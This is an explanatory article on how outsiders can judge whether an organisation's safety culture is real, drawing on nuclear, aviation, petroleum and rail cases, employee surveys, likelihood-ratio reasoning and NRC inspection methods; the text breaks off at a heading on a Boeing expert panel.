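# How to tell whether an organisation's safety culture is real: evidence from regulated industries and AI developers

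## What safety culture is, and why stating it proves little

Safety culture is the set of shared priorities and habits that determine how much weight safety gets in an organisation's everyday choices. It affects whether a control-room crew stops over an odd reading, whether a manager puts off a repair until after the busy season, and whether an engineer mentions a doubt. The idea comes from nuclear power. Oil companies, airlines, railways, space agencies and banks have since taken it up, and people now ask about the safety culture of companies that develop artificial intelligence.

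After a serious failure, an organisation usually announces that safety comes first. Someone outside it then has to decide whether to believe this, as the US nuclear regulator did before it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio restart. Outsiders can easily find out an organisation's stated priorities, but they need to know its enacted priorities, meaning what its decisions show comes first.

### Chernobyl and the 1991 definition

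On 26 April 1986, a test at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine destroyed the fourth unit's reactor. That August, Soviet scientists presented their account of the accident at a meeting of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts who advise the agency's head, then coined the term "safety culture" in its summary report.

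The panel at first relied on the Soviet account, which blamed the operators almost entirely. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which drew on two later Soviet reports, placed much of the blame elsewhere. Because of a design flaw, the emergency control rods could at first speed up the reaction in the lower part of the core as they dropped from their highest position. Staff at another plant, Ignalina, had discovered this in 1983, but nobody corrected it. The authorities had also approved the basic design although it failed many of the country's own requirements. The panel still thought that the operators had acted with very poor judgement, but it now found the safety culture deficient among designers and regulators as well. Much of what a safety culture requires seemed to have "existed in regulations, but these were not enforced", so an outsider who read only the rules would have misjudged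 Soviet nuclear safety.

The panel had published its definition a year earlier, in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), because people were using the term widely without agreeing on what it meant or how to assess it. It defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, "as an overriding priority", safety issues at a nuclear plant get the attention they deserve. The agency's 2016 wording, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), is almost the same but covers radiation protection and safety generally.

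The panel thought good procedures were not enough if people merely followed them mechanically. Because attitudes such as a questioning mind are intangible, it proposed to judge them by their tangible results. It predicted that everyone in the industry would read the description and reply, "But this is what we do already", so it included a long list of questions for organisations to ask themselves.

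The panel did not fully follow its own warning, though. It wrote that attitudes, decisions and methods of operation at the top of a company show the real priority of safety, but in the next paragraph it called the company's written safety policy "the primary indication" of commitment. Decisions are the better guide, and research on organisations in general helps explain why.

### Three levels of culture, and the difference from climate

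The organisational psychologist Edgar Schein described culture as having three levels. Artefacts are what a visitor can see, such as procedures, inspection reports, posters and the organisation chart. Stated values (Schein's word is "espoused") are what people say they believe in. Underlying assumptions are what everyone takes for granted and nobody writes down. A factory might have a poster that tells workers to stop the line when in doubt, and a policy that puts safety before output. But if its workers also understand, without having been told, that anyone who stops the line in the last week of the quarter won't be promoted, they will act on that understanding that week rather than on the poster or the policy.

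*Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture* (Guldenmund, 2010) argues from this model that members of a culture cannot see its core either, and mostly notice it when they meet a contrasting culture. Asking them about it directly is therefore no use, and policy documents and questionnaire answers are both doubtful evidence. Schein's own advice, quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture*, is to look for places where practice conflicts with stated values, and then to find out what drives the practice. *Safety Culture* (Besnard, Boissières and colleagues, 2018), a guide from a French industrial safety institute, lists such conflicts from the analysis of major accidents: performance reviews rewarded productivity and gave no credit for safety work, budget cuts affected safety posts, and managers dismissed warnings.

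Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is what employees say at a given moment, usually in a survey, about how seriously safety is taken. Guldenmund treats it as one way to measure culture, through questionnaires. In Schein's terms, a survey captures stated values but may miss the assumptions beneath them, which is one possible reason surveys predict accidents poorly. Many writers use "culture" and "climate" interchangeably, so a company that reports a strong safety culture may only be reporting good survey results.

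### Why organisations keep rules they do not follow

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists Meyer and Rowan offered an explanation for gaps between policy and practice that does not depend on deceit. Laws, courts, professions and public opinion determine what a proper organisation ought to have, such as a personnel department, a research unit or a safety programme. An organisation that adopts these things gains legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve its work. But general rules often fit particular jobs badly, and following them costs money. The stable solution is to keep the formal structure for outsiders to see while daily work goes on without regard to it, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

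They also described how the arrangement survives. Managers delegate work to professionals and do not look at it closely. Goals become vague and data on results disappear; their example is hospitals that try to ignore information about cure rates. Inspection becomes ceremonial. Accrediting agencies, boards and government bodies cooperate because checking openly expresses distrust, and they find it easier to accept credentials at face value.

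If Meyer and Rowan are right, managers' sincerity is weak evidence that a safety culture is real. They describe the confidence that people inside such an organisation show as "in no way fraudulent". A director may sincerely vouch for the safety programme and still be wrong about what happens on the night shift.

Meyer and Rowan's paper is theoretical, and its main examples are schools and hospitals, so how far it applies to a refinery or a reactor is debatable. They expected decoupling, the separation of formal structure from real work, mostly where outsiders cannot easily appraise the output. The two have to stay close where customers can inspect the product, as they can with a refinery's petrol. Outsiders cannot easily judge a refinery's process safety, meaning the prevention of rare, large accidents such as explosions, because a careless plant and a careful one can both go ten years without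 a disaster. By this criterion, safety programmes against rare accidents look like good candidates for decoupling, even in firms that are otherwise tightly run.

### What makes a signal worth believing

*Job Market Signaling* (Michael Spence, 1973) offers a theory of when an outsider should be impressed. It considers an employer who cannot observe how productive applicants are and has to go by things like education. Education separates more productive applicants from less productive ones only if getting it takes more effort, time or money for the less productive. If it took the same for everybody, everybody would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

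In Spence's numerical example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. An amount *y* of schooling costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones half of *y*. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose schooling reaches some threshold and 1 to everyone else, so reaching the threshold earns a worker 1 extra. If the threshold is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers reach it, because it costs them less than 1 and would cost the others more than 1. Both groups reach a threshold below 1 and neither reaches one above 2, so in those cases the employer can't use schooling to tell them apart.

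A costly signal of safety is an act that an organisation indifferent to safety would find too expensive to imitate. Calling off a profitable product launch because of a hazard can be such a signal. It costs a sincere company and an indifferent one the same revenue, but the sincere company also gets a reduction in the risk of harm, which it wanted, while the indifferent company gets only the effect on its reputation. An advertising campaign about safety may cost millions, but it is not a signal of this kind because it costs both companies the same and buys both the same goodwill.

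The size of the reward also matters. If the extra pay in Spence's example were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would have to lie between 2 and 4 to sort the workers. A threshold of 1.5, which worked before, would fail because everybody would now find it worth reaching. An operator whose licence depends on a regulator's opinion is in roughly this position. It may well pay for new managers, outside consultants and months of retraining whatever it thinks about safety, so these measures reveal less in a crisis than in a quiet year.

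Spence left out reputations for honesty because job applicants are in the market too rarely to build them. Power companies and banks deal with the same regulators for decades, so their record of keeping or breaking promises is also evidence.

### A test for evidence

Evidence counts in favour of a real safety culture only as far as a merely stated culture would be less likely to produce it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the culture is real, divided by its probability if the culture is only stated. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the odds that the culture is real after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by this ratio.

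As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 organisations look alike from outside, and that 300 have a real safety culture while the other 700 only claim to. The chance that any one of them has a real safety culture is 30%.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 organisations have a real safety culture, and all 1,000 survey their employees. Organisations with a real culture get a good result with probability 0.9, and the others with probability 0.7, since staff everywhere tend to know which answers management would like. Then 270 organisations with a real culture and 490 without one would get good results. A good result therefore raises the probability that an organisation has a real culture only from 30% to about 36%.

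Suppose instead that the organisation halts a product launch over a safety concern. Not every launch gives cause for a halt, so assume that half of the organisations with a real culture would halt one in a given period, compared with one in twenty of the others. That makes 150 of the 300 organisations with a real culture and 35 of the 700 without one. The chance that this organisation's culture is real is now 150 out of 185, or about 81%.

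| Evidence (all figures invented) | Probability if real | Probability if only stated | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the culture is real, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published safety policy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 30% |
| A good survey result | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 36% |
| A poor survey result | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 13% |
| A halted product launch | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 81% |
| No halted launch in the same period | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 18% |

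The halted launch is stronger evidence than a good survey, even though a real safety culture is less likely to produce it, because organisations without such a culture would so rarely halt a launch. Bad news can also count for more than good news from the same source. On these figures, a poor survey lowers the estimate by 17 percentage points, while a good one raises it by six. Five good surveys in a row would raise the estimate to about 60% if they were independent, but a company that coached its staff for one survey will presumably coach them for the next, so the repeats add less evidence.

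Nobody knows the probabilities for any real organisation, so the calculation cannot settle a case. It does help readers focus on what an organisation that only talked about safety would have done in the same position. If a regulator ordered the halt, or the product was not selling, such an organisation would have halted too, and the ratio falls towards 1.

By this standard, some of the panel's 1991 questions look much better than others. One question on the IAEA list is whether the company has issued a safety policy, and nearly every company can answer yes. Two others are how often production needs interrupt scheduled training, and whether anyone can point to a promotion that depended on the candidate's attitude to safety. A company that only professes to care about safety would find those two harder to answer well, at least if the person asking can check the records.

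### Degrees, departments and doubts about the concept

Safety culture comes in degrees and differs from one part of an organisation to another, so "real or only stated" is a simplification. In Gilbert, Journé and colleagues' *Safety Cultures, Safety Models* (2018), Stian Antonsen describes how boundaries form between departments, ranks and professions. Executives, engineers and operators face different problems and may see the same hazard differently. A maintenance crew may be careful about safety while the head office that sets its budget is not. The 30% in the example should therefore apply to a narrower claim, such as "when safety and the schedule conflict in this department, safety usually wins".

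Some scholars doubt that safety culture can be measured. *What is safety culture?*, from Britain's rail safety body RSSB, concedes that no universal definition or model exists. In Gilbert and colleagues' volume, the safety consultant Dominic Cooper cites a count of more than 50 definitions. His review of thirty years of research found a weak link or none between people's attitudes and safety performance, and he advises companies to work on management systems and behaviour instead. The models of safety culture that his review favours include his own. Guldenmund argues that researchers who study culture are supposed to describe it without judging, while the idea of safety involves judgement from the start. He also questions whether a second researcher in the same company would uncover the same hidden assumptions.

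The sociologist Andrew Hopkins goes furthest, proposing in the same volume to drop the term "safety culture" and study collective practices, "the way we do things around here". He argues that if safety culture means that safety is the overriding priority, very few organisations have one, yet most people who use the term assume that every organisation has one, good or bad.

These objections count against attempts to score a culture. They are weaker against the likelihood-ratio test, which assumes only that organisations with different priorities will sometimes act differently. Hopkins replaces the question "how good is the safety culture?" with "what priority does the organisation give to safety?", which its budgets, promotions and delayed start-ups can all help to answer.

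## Employee surveys and maturity ratings

Questionnaires are easier for outsiders to arrange than studies of budgets, promotions and delayed start-ups, which require access to an organisation's records. Every employee can receive the questionnaire in the same week, and a board or regulator can compare the score with last year's. Researchers who have checked such scores against injury counts and inspection findings have mostly found a modest link. In two cases, though, an accident followed a survey, and investigators found faults in things that employees had rated well.

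### How answers become a rating

Most questionnaires ask employees how far they agree with a list of statements. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, put 110 statements to staff at nearly every US nuclear plant. Staff rated each statement, such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers used factor analysis, which groups statements whose answers rise and fall together, to find nine themes, such as willingness to raise concerns and quality of training. They then dropped 50 statements, mainly ones that seemed to confuse people, repeated others or had little to do with the rest. A plant's score was its respondents' average answer to the remaining 60.

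The overall average was 5.61, between "somewhat agree" and "agree". Morrow and colleagues point out that nobody has established a score that separates a healthy safety culture from an unhealthy one, so the number is mainly useful for comparing plants with each other.

Maturity ladders instead rate organisations in words. The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations into pathological, bureaucratic and generative types, according to how information flows through them. The psychologist Patrick Hudson renamed the middle type "calculative" and added two more, making five rungs. In a pathological organisation, people only try not to get caught. A reactive one pays attention after an accident, a calculative one relies on its rules and systems, and a proactive one looks for problems in advance. In a generative organisation, safety is part of all the work. Hudson theorises that organisations have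 fewer accidents as they climb the ladder.

Someone has to decide which maturity level an organisation has reached. *Can a company really measure its own Safety Culture* (Perry, Hannevik and Grøndahl, 2016) describes how DNV GL, a technical assurance and consulting company with about 15,000 staff, rated itself in 2015. A project team collected survey answers, interviews and accident data, then met for a day to sort the findings into five maturity levels on each of seven dimensions, such as collaboration and competence. The final rating therefore depended on the judgement of people rating their own employer.

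Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, built the rungs into the questionnaire. They gave members of a Dutch air force helicopter squadron 28 sets of five descriptions, and asked them to pick the one in each set that best fitted their workplace. Each description stood for a rung, but they came in random order and in wording as neutral as the researchers could make it, so that nobody could easily spot the "right" answer. The squadron's rung on each item was the one that most people chose. These were the choices on one of the items about breaking rules:

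| Rung | Description (paraphrased) | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Generative | The squadron trusts crews to recognise when they should question a rule | 63% |
| Proactive | Crews may depart from the rules if they discuss it beforehand | 19% |
| Calculative | Breaking a rule is unacceptable, even if the rule seems not to fit | 19% |
| Reactive | People can break rules unnoticed, especially when the last incident was long ago | 0% |
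| Pathological | Nobody cares about the rules as long as they don't get caught | 0% |

This item also shows a problem with the idea of a ladder. Crews have the most freedom to break rules at the top and at the bottom. A crew that skips a procedure because its commanders trust it may look the same as one that skips it because nobody is checking. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues rescored the item so that the two ends counted alike. That makes sense, but it means the item no longer measures progress up a ladder.

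### Two surveys that preceded accidents

Employees on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform, answered a safety culture survey in 2003 that used an ordinary five-point agreement scale. A gas blowout on the platform in 2004 led to two investigations, and Stian Antonsen compared the survey with them in a 2009 article. According to Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues' summary, the survey had little predictive value, and its results were the opposite of what the investigators found. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues wondered whether detailed descriptions of working life would do better, and an accident soon allowed them to test this.

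In September 2013, 31 of the helicopter squadron's 76 pilots and crew members returned the questionnaire. In October, one of its crews was taxiing after a training flight when a marshaller directed them to a parking spot beside another helicopter. The crew thought the spot was too tight and decided to park on the other side of that helicopter, and the marshaller left, annoyed. The crew continued without a marshaller, and the rotor blades hit a light post in the middle of a 270-degree turn.

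An air force committee investigated, without the researchers. The researchers then matched its findings to the subjects in their questionnaire:

| Subject | Most common answer on one item in September | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking rules | The squadron trusts crews to recognise when they should question a rule (63%) | The crew departed from standard radio calls and turned left without the loadmaster's clearance |
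| Safety and the mission | Safety is part of every aspect of my job (52%) | Nobody had written down the risks of the site, and crews had never seen the light posts as a danger |
| Openness | Leaders and colleagues encourage me to report unsafe conditions (46%) | The co-pilot noticed the post and did not mention it |
| Personal limits | Watching each other for stress or fatigue is a regular part of the job (73%) | The crew were distracted, and the co-pilot irritated, but they did nothing about it |
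| Learning | Nothing changes after a safety report (39%) | A helicopter had hit a container while taxiing three years earlier |

The squadron had rated itself well on the first four subjects, but the investigation pointed to weaknesses in them. The survey was more accurate on learning. Answers were mixed, but the largest group said that reports change nothing, and the squadron had had a similar accident before. The survey also matched the investigation's findings on whether crew members felt free to act on their own judgement of what was safe. In the survey, 87% said they did, and the crew used their own judgement when they turned down the marshaller's spot, which is how they came to be near the post.

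Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues conclude that the survey predicted the outcome inversely. Their evidence may not support so strong a conclusion, because the comparison depends on how they sorted the committee's findings. Three of the six findings they classed as rule-breaking only state that the air force has to follow military aviation requirements and that staff must know them. They placed the co-pilot's irritation with the marshaller on the pathological rung, but another reader might have seen an ordinary bad moment. Eleven findings did not fit any of their subjects. The 31 people surveyed were also describing how the squadron usually works, while the committee was describing a few minutes involving one crew.

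The investigation isn't obviously the more accurate account, either. Antonsen prefers investigations because an organisation that has just had an accident badly wants to know why. But investigators know the outcome, and an overlooked hazard looks more like a symptom of poor culture after it has caused an accident. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of the Norwegian petroleum industry, warns that investigators who explain an accident by poor culture may stop looking for causes too early.

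A single accident in a well-rated squadron is also weak evidence against a survey. Suppose a survey rates 900 squadrons well and 100 poorly, and in a given year 1% of the well-rated squadrons and 3% of the poorly rated ones have an accident. The survey is quite informative, since a poor rating means three times the risk, but nine of the year's twelve accidents happen in well-rated squadrons. A researcher who starts from an accident and looks up the earlier survey will therefore usually find a good rating, even if the survey works.

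Each of the two cases can refute the strong claim that a good rating rules out the kind of accident it covers, but neither can show that ratings are useless on average, let alone that good ones are a bad sign. To test those claims, researchers would also need data on squadrons and platforms that were surveyed and had no accidents.

### Injuries, shutdowns and the order of events

Studies that cover many workplaces can better answer the question. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) and *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) are meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. The main figures, as given by Morrow and colleagues, are a correlation of −0.39 between an organisation's safety climate and its safety outcomes in Christian's six studies, and −0.24 between climate and injury rates in Beus's eleven. According to *How is safety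 climate formed* (He, 2019), these and other meta-analyses, including one by Nahrgang and colleagues (2011), show that climate is a robust predictor of safety outcomes.

A correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and the minus sign here means that workplaces with better scores have fewer accidents or injuries. Squaring it gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, about 15% for the first figure and 6% for the second. Most of the difference in injury rates between workplaces therefore reflects other factors or luck. Climate correlates more strongly with safe behaviour, from 0.43 to 0.61, but employees in those studies reported their own behaviour. Someone who wants to please management will give flattering answers to both sets of questions, which raises the correlation.

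Researchers call a safety climate survey a leading indicator if it predicts later accidents and a lagging indicator if it reflects earlier ones. Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, and Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014), in *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, examined both possibilities in the chemical industry. When Beus and colleagues pooled the evidence, they found that injuries predicted an organisation's climate better than climate predicted injuries. This is plausible, since people who have seen a colleague get hurt will probably rate their employer lower. A good score is therefore less useful to an outsider, who could have learnt from the injury log that few people had been hurt recently.

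The evidence is mixed. An earlier meta-analysis by Clarke (2006), which Morrow and colleagues also cite, found a stronger link between safety climate and accidents in studies that counted accidents after the survey (0.35) than in those that counted earlier ones (0.22), though only six studies counted later accidents. In a five-year study by Neal and Griffin, climate influenced how safely people behaved, and behaviour predicted the next year's accidents, but climate did not predict those accidents directly.

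Morrow and colleagues' own study is the most thorough for a hazardous industry. An earlier review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, had found it easier to get evidence that culture affects safety from chemical plants than from nuclear ones. Morrow worked for that regulator and Koves for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, so they had data on almost the whole industry. They invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each of 63 sites in the summer of 2010 and got 2,876 usable replies. They then compared each site's average score with eleven measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011. Six of them were:

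| Correlation with the site's survey score | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety allegations made to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Level of regulatory oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Injury rate among staff | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The asterisks mark statistically significant results, which chance alone would produce less than one time in twenty. Over the two years, 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall score were significant, where chance would have produced about one. The link is evidently real, at least in this industry. Some of the changes from one year to the next may be noise, however, because with only 63 sites the difference between −0.21 and −0.36 could be due to chance.

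If scores and shutdowns both followed a bell curve, a correlation of −0.27 would mean that about 59% of sites in the better half of the survey were also in the better half for shutdowns the next year, compared with 41% of sites in the worse half. That gives a rough likelihood ratio of 1.4, which justifies only a small change of mind. It is close to the 1.3 assumed for a good survey in the invented example earlier, but it applies to good performance rather than to a real safety culture.

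Even the 2011 correlations do not prove that the survey could predict a plant's performance. A plant that runs badly one year will often run badly the next, so if employees' answers in 2010 only reflected that year's reactor trips, they would also correlate with the trips of 2011. The survey adds information only if it improves on a forecast from the previous year's record alone, and the study did not test this. The results for regulatory oversight are suggestive, because low scores in 2010 correlated with closer oversight in 2011 but not significantly with oversight in 2010. Morrow and colleagues think staff may notice problems building up before the regulator has to act, but they stress that a single survey cannot establish cause and effect.

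A newer study gives less support. *Interpretive Guide to "Understanding the relationship between safety culture and safety performance"* (King and Hammond, 2023) presents research at a contractor that manages tanks of radioactive waste at Hanford, in Washington State. The researchers surveyed its workforce in 2017 and 2020 and compared the answers with 29 indicators, from first-aid cases to the age of unresolved problems. They report statistically significant relationships, but only 6% of the correlations with monthly figures and 2% of those with quarterly figures were significant, and about 5% would be significant by chance alone. One of the links they found in a further analysis was also the opposite of what would be expected. In 2020, better ratings for leaders' commitment to safety were associated with more sudden events such as pipe breaks and valve failures. The researchers suggest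 that visits by executives distract people from their work. That may be true, but the opposite result could have been explained equally well.

### Minor injuries and rare disasters

The two accident cases and the meta-analyses conflict less than they seem to, because the meta-analyses mostly deal with injuries, which are common enough to count and compare. In a study by Zohar that Morrow and colleagues describe, the climate in a manufacturer's work groups predicted minor injuries needing medical attention over five months. Blowouts and reactor accidents are too rare to study this way. According to the Hanford study, reprinted in King and Hammond's guide, accidents and even near misses are so rare at US energy facilities generally that a survey has almost nothing to predict.

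Evidence about cuts and falls may not apply to explosions. In the nuclear study, scores on a questionnaire about nuclear safety were related to shutdowns and inspection findings but had no significant relation to staff injuries in either year. A questionnaire about hard hats and handrails could well track injuries but miss the risk of a major accident. *Assessing safety culture* (Wright, Canham and Watson, 2017) discusses the case for specifying which area of safety an assessment covers, such as occupational safety or process safety. After the Texas City explosion, BP's refinery workers answered a survey specifically about process safety. A company that reports a good "safety" score without saying which kind of safety it asked about tells outsiders little about its largest risks.

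Even when a survey covers the right hazard, researchers can only check its results against lesser events, such as shutdowns, leaks or overdue repairs. Correlations between survey results and these events cannot show whether the events warn of a disaster, because that depends on the plant's engineering.

### Getting more out of a survey

Some survey questions are almost useless because nearly everyone gives the same answer. In the nuclear study, statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns" averaged 6.54 out of 7, and this group of statements had no significant link with most measures of performance. People were more critical of their employer. Statements about management's commitment to safety, including one on whether the plant routinely rewarded people for reporting problems, averaged 5.07, the lowest of the nine themes.

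In 2009 Norway's rail safety authority renewed the authorisation of the Norwegian National Rail Administration, which runs the country's railway infrastructure, on condition that it improve its safety management and culture. The Administration hired DNV (later DNV GL) to assess the culture in 2010 and again in 2011. Rolfsen (2012), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, reports that managers gave much higher and more uniform scores to questions containing the word "safety" than to questions about safety that avoided the word. When DNV asked why, a typical reply was that their "organisational reflexes kick in" at the word "safety".

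DNV also conducted more than 200 interviews over the two assessments, which allowed it to check the questionnaire results. Employees had scored the organisation quite high on reporting, but in interviews they explained that they reported faulty equipment and incidents involving outside organisations, not their own or their colleagues' mistakes. They expected punishment, and many considered it disloyal to report a workmate. With only the questionnaire, DNV would have concluded that reporting was healthy. While DNV was finishing the first round of interviews, empty freight cars rolled out of control from a shunting yard down to the port of Oslo and killed three people.

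After the first report, the administration held safety workshops for all employees and worked particularly hard to learn from incidents. By 2011 scores had risen on nearly every dimension and the number of reported incidents had grown dramatically, but DNV did not believe that the culture had changed. The scores had risen about equally everywhere, although the work on learning should have raised that dimension most. Except for some managers, most interviewees struggled to name anything they now did differently. The number of reports had gone up mainly because the administration had started to combine several sources in one database. Rolfsen attributes the higher scores to employees noticing management's new interest in safety. That is somewhat encouraging, but an organisation that wanted only a better score could have got one in the same way.

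Rolfsen recommends against relying on questionnaires alone. He worked for a firm that sells assessments that include interviews, so he had an interest in saying so, but his evidence is persuasive because the same employees gave a different impression on a questionnaire than when an interviewer asked them for examples.

Averages hide disagreement, which is often the most useful part of a survey. Ten people answering on a seven-point scale average 5.6 if one answers 7, four answer 6 and five answer 5. They also average 5.6 if seven answer 7, two answer 3 and one answers 1, but in that case the three low scorers may know something that the rest do not. The helicopter squadron's ratings could mislead in the same way, because they were based on the most popular answer. On another question about rule-breaking, 45% chose the proactive description, in which crews break rules only for safety reasons,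 but 32% chose one in which management sometimes breaks its word for operational advantage. An inspector could usefully start with the 32%.

It also helps to compare ranks and departments. If managers think people speak up freely and the night shift disagrees, the gap is worth investigating even when the overall average is high. The Norwegian railway had such a gap in 2011, when some managers could describe changes in daily work that most other employees could not. Small groups make these comparisons hard to report confidentially. Only two of the squadron's 31 respondents were senior managers, so a breakdown by rank would have come close to publishing their individual answers.

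Employees also need to believe that their answers are safe. At DNV GL an independent firm ran the survey, and 72% of staff replied. When the company invited 269 employees to an interview with its own project team, only 54 took part. Perry and colleagues mention absences and poor English as reasons, but also suspect that some people did not want to talk openly with a colleague. At Hanford only the outside researchers saw the completed forms, but about a fifth of those who replied in 2017 still would not state their job category.

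Anonymity protects employees from an angry manager, but not from what a bad overall result might do to their workplace, so they can still have reason to give flattering answers. When employees at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant answered a survey in November 2003, the reactor was shut down and its owner wanted permission to restart it, so they had good reason to make things sound better than they were.

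## Interviews, observation and document review by inspectors

An inspector who visits a plant can ask employees for examples, watch them work, and read records they wrote before anyone expected an inspection. Visits take far more time than questionnaires, so the US nuclear regulator reserves full inspections of this kind for plants already in trouble.

In a 2011 policy statement, the NRC defined safety culture as the values and behaviours that result from a "collective commitment by leaders and individuals to emphasize safety over competing goals". The agency's current guide for assessors, from April 2025, covers ten traits of safety culture that they can look for, including leaders' decisions, the handling of known problems, a questioning attitude and an environment in which people raise concerns. The guide is part of inspection procedure 95003, which the agency uses when a plant's performance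 has seriously declined.

### Choosing the interviewees

A manager who picks the interviewees can leave out people with complaints. The NRC's assessors therefore choose names at random from the staff roster, department by department. They aim to interview about 20% of workers and supervisors in the departments closest to the failures that prompted the inspection, and about 10% in other departments. They also interview every department head and all managers above them. If someone is ill or on the wrong shift, the assessors agree on a substitute with the operator, and they ask about any substitute they did not expect.

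The size of the sample matters most when only a few people know about a problem. Suppose that five of the 50 people in a maintenance department know that their supervisor signs off checks nobody has done. A random 10% sample has a 42% chance of including at least one of those five, and a 20% sample has a 69% chance. If the operator chose the sample, the chance could be zero. Even if inspectors interview someone who knows, that person may not tell them.

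### Asking for examples

Many of the NRC's sample questions ask for an incident from the past year rather than an opinion. Assessors can then compare the answer with records that they request from the operator. The pairings here are illustrative:

| Interviewee | Question (paraphrased) | A record to compare with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Has your supervisor stopped or delayed a job because of a nuclear safety concern? | Reports in the plant's system for correcting problems |
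| Worker | Have you ever turned down overtime because you were too tired, and how did your supervisor respond? | Overtime figures and exceptions to the limits |
| Supervisor | How do you encourage your staff to bring you concerns? | Job performance reviews, with names removed |
| Manager | How do you avoid discouraging reports when there is pressure to meet production goals? | Minutes of management meetings, and the rules for bonuses |

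Anyone who has read the safety policy can say that safety comes first, but it is harder to make up a story about stopping a job for safety reasons and have colleagues confirm it. Assessors ask workers where they would take a concern without listing the official channels, because a list could hide that a worker had never heard of them.

Assessors also hold group interviews, which last 90 to 120 minutes. If a supervisor turns up in a group of workers, the assessors ask the supervisor to leave. They also offer a private talk to anyone who wants one. Groups save time and get people talking, but a few participants may dominate and the rest may feel pressure to agree. The agency advises against group interviews for sensitive subjects, or where participants worry about confidentiality.

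### Watching meetings and reading records

Assessors watch shift handovers, briefings before a job, training, and the meetings in which managers decide how urgent each reported problem is. In those meetings, they note whether anyone changed a problem's priority and whether anyone objected. When a project comes up, they note whether others raise nuclear safety with the person responsible or only deadlines and costs.

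A single meeting in which somebody mentions safety is weak evidence of a safety culture, so the NRC asks assessors to plan a minimum number of observations. If observation is the main evidence on a trait, they plan at least 25 in a one-week inspection, or at least 15 if observation only supports other evidence. Budget meetings may involve the most revealing choices, but they happen too rarely to be observed that many times.

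Assessors can request a year's minutes from senior management and budget meetings and look for signs that safety had priority over cost. They can also ask for the history of job cuts and for entry logs that show how much time managers spend in the plant. They read a sample of performance reviews from each department to check whether reviewers followed the company's guidance on balancing safety and production. This check compares the company's stated priorities with the ones it acts on quite directly, and the reviewers usually weren't writing for an inspector.

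### Checking the sources against each other

The NRC requires at least two methods and at least two assessors, working independently, for every trait. It treats a conclusion as valid if different methods support it and as reliable if different assessors reach it. When results conflict, the lead assessor can add interviews or observations, or study a particular event in depth.

The agency worries most if senior managers' behaviour clearly conflicts with the traits, if one critical department is weak on several of them, or if weaknesses appear in most departments. Low morale counts only if it contributes significantly to a weak safety culture. This seems right, since people can dislike their employer and still do careful work.

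Assessors are not allowed to rely on what one interviewee tells them unless another source confirms it. This rule protects the operator from an employee with a grudge, but it could also lead assessors to disregard the only interviewee who knows that checks were not done. Following up such remarks would reduce that risk, and the agency does tell assessors to note signs of an underlying concern for later.

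### Starting with the operator's own assessment

NRC staff begin a 95003 assessment by evaluating an assessment that the operator has commissioned from a third party, along with the operator's plan for improvement. They review the third party's method and can then interview employees themselves. Under the NRC's (2011) version of the procedure, the agency uses the results to decide how much more to do, from a narrow check to a full assessment.

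An operator's self-assessment before an inspection saves inspectors' time and helps them decide which departments to concentrate on. It also keeps responsibility with the operator, which has to run the plant after the inspectors leave. The assessment is also evidence. If the operator identified serious weaknesses that inspectors then confirm, it can evidently see its own faults and is willing to put them in writing. If it reported no weaknesses and inspectors find many, the discrepancy is evidence about the management as well as the plant.

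Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) relies on operators' assessments even more. Under ONR's *Safety culture assessment and improvement* (2025), inspectors mainly judge whether the operator's approach is broadly consistent with good practice. An operator should assess itself thoroughly at least every five years, commission an independent assessment at least every ten, and run something like a short survey every year. A survey without interviews or observation is usually inadequate.

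Some of the British standards look lenient. ONR considers a response rate above 30% adequate when an operator surveys its whole workforce. If 310 of 1,000 employees reply and 80% of them are positive, the operator knows that 248 people are satisfied but doesn't know what the 690 who didn't reply think. For interviews, ONR suggests that an experienced assessor may need only 16, or eight focus groups, but should continue until they produce nothing new. It warns operators not to rely on volunteers alone, because people who don't volunteer often have valuable views, and suggests inviting those likely to offer the most insight. This is a normal research method, but it lets the operator choose who takes part. Random selection from a roster prevents this.

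Waiting for the operator can also delay the NRC's own evaluation. At plants one step short of a 95003 inspection, the NRC reviews whether the operator understands what its failures imply about safety culture, and may ask for an independent assessment. A later NRC review of the programme recommended that the agency be able to do its own evaluation a step earlier still, when circumstances warrant it.

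### The expert panel on Boeing

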